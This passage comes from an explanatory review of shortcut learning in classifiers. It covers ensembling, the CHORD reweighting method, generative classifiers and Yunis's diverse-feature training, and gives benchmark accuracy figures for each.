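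This calculation draws a random class for each spurious feature independently. If all the spurious features shared one draw, the three in a single model would always outvote its two core features, and the six in the combined model would always outvote its four. Both models would then be wrong whenever the shared draw gave the wrong class, which is two-thirds of the time. Moving to another hospital could change the spurious features together in this way, because many cues in an X-ray depend on the hospital.

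The combined model also has twice as many core features, which matters for any comparison with the path-multiplicity condition. For a single model with $n_v$ core and $n_s$ spurious features, Lin and colleagues show that accuracy on the new data rises with

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

If the number of core features stays fixed, adding spurious ones lowers $t$ until there are $n_v/(1-p)$ of them and raises it after that. With five core features, the turning point is 10 spurious features if half the links break and 50 if 90% break. If all of them break, more spurious features always hurt, as in the earlier majority-vote calculation.

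Lin and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit in every training picture. They trained two networks from different random starts and added up their outputs:

| Probability $p$ that a patch's link breaks | First network | Second network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.8 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.9 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

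Combining the networks helped less as more of the links between patches and labels broke. With a single patch, it helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut. Combining also works less well when one model is much more confident than the other, because the more confident model's mistakes then dominate. Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident in this way, and reducing its overconfidence raised the average accuracy of WiSE-FT from 63.0% to 64.9%.

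### Remedies without a list of paths

Developers rarely know every spurious feature in their data. CHORD, the method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, uses other pretrained networks to look for exceptions. It uses each network to split every class in two, separating the examples that look more like another class than their own. CHORD then checks each split in the features of the classifier it is correcting. If suppressing the difference between the two parts moves a misplaced example back to its own class, CHORD gives that example more weight when retraining the last layer.

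Worst-group accuracy on the usual benchmarks was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

Without any group labels, CHORD did better than group DRO on three of the four datasets. Each of these benchmarks measures only one known shortcut, so they cannot show whether CHORD shifted the network to another. In a more informative test on recordings of emotional speech, CHORD improved worst-group accuracy whether the researchers grouped the speakers by sex, race, age, or a combination of sex and race. Like other ways of retraining the last layer, CHORD fails if the network never learned the core feature.

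The generative classifiers described earlier do not need a list of spurious features either. To classify an image, they add noise to it, use a diffusion model to remove the noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest error. To classify text, they put a class marker before the first word and choose the class whose marker makes the words most probable.

Besides the gains already described on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports improvements on data from new sources. Accuracy on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. On satellite images from a later period, accuracy in the worst region rose from 27.5% to 35.8%.

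The training signal helps explain these results. On CivilComments, an ordinary classifier's gradient soon vanished for comments that fitted the shortcut, while the generative classifier's stayed about as large for those comments as for the exceptions. Training an ordinary classifier to also model the text, without regard to its class, did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the added task and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

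Generative classifiers are also biased toward features that vary little within a class. In a simple model with one core and one spurious feature, the generative method made almost no use of the spurious one when the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15. When the researchers raised this to 0.6, ordinary classification did better than the generative method on both familiar and altered data. Generative classifiers may therefore help less when the core feature varies more within a class than the shortcut does. Diffusion models are also too slow to use as classifiers for most practical purposes, because they must process each picture many times for every class.

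In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) closed paths without specifying which features to block. Each training image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half predicted the label perfectly. Yunis trained a small network, identified the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, and then trained a new network that could not use those directions. This process was repeated for many rounds.

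The first networks relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the digits made nearly all of their predictions wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. Networks in later rounds used finer and finer details of the digits, and they started to use the vehicle photographs only after many rounds. Swapping the vehicles then made more than 60% of predictions wrong. Learning moved from one path to the next, and the core feature came last because it was the hardest to learn. The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary test pictures.

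The method did not work for larger networks, which seemed to relearn the same features in a different arrangement. Yunis instead penalised each new network for representing pictures the way earlier ones did. After training the networks on ImageNet, Yunis fitted a linear classifier to the combined features of several of them and tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 other classes. Accuracy was 35.7% with the penalty and 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random start. This measures how useful the features are for a new task, and does not directly show that the networks used fewer shortcuts.

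The penalty did not improve language models. Their internal representations became less alike, but the gradients from predicting the next word remained similar. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without learning different functions.
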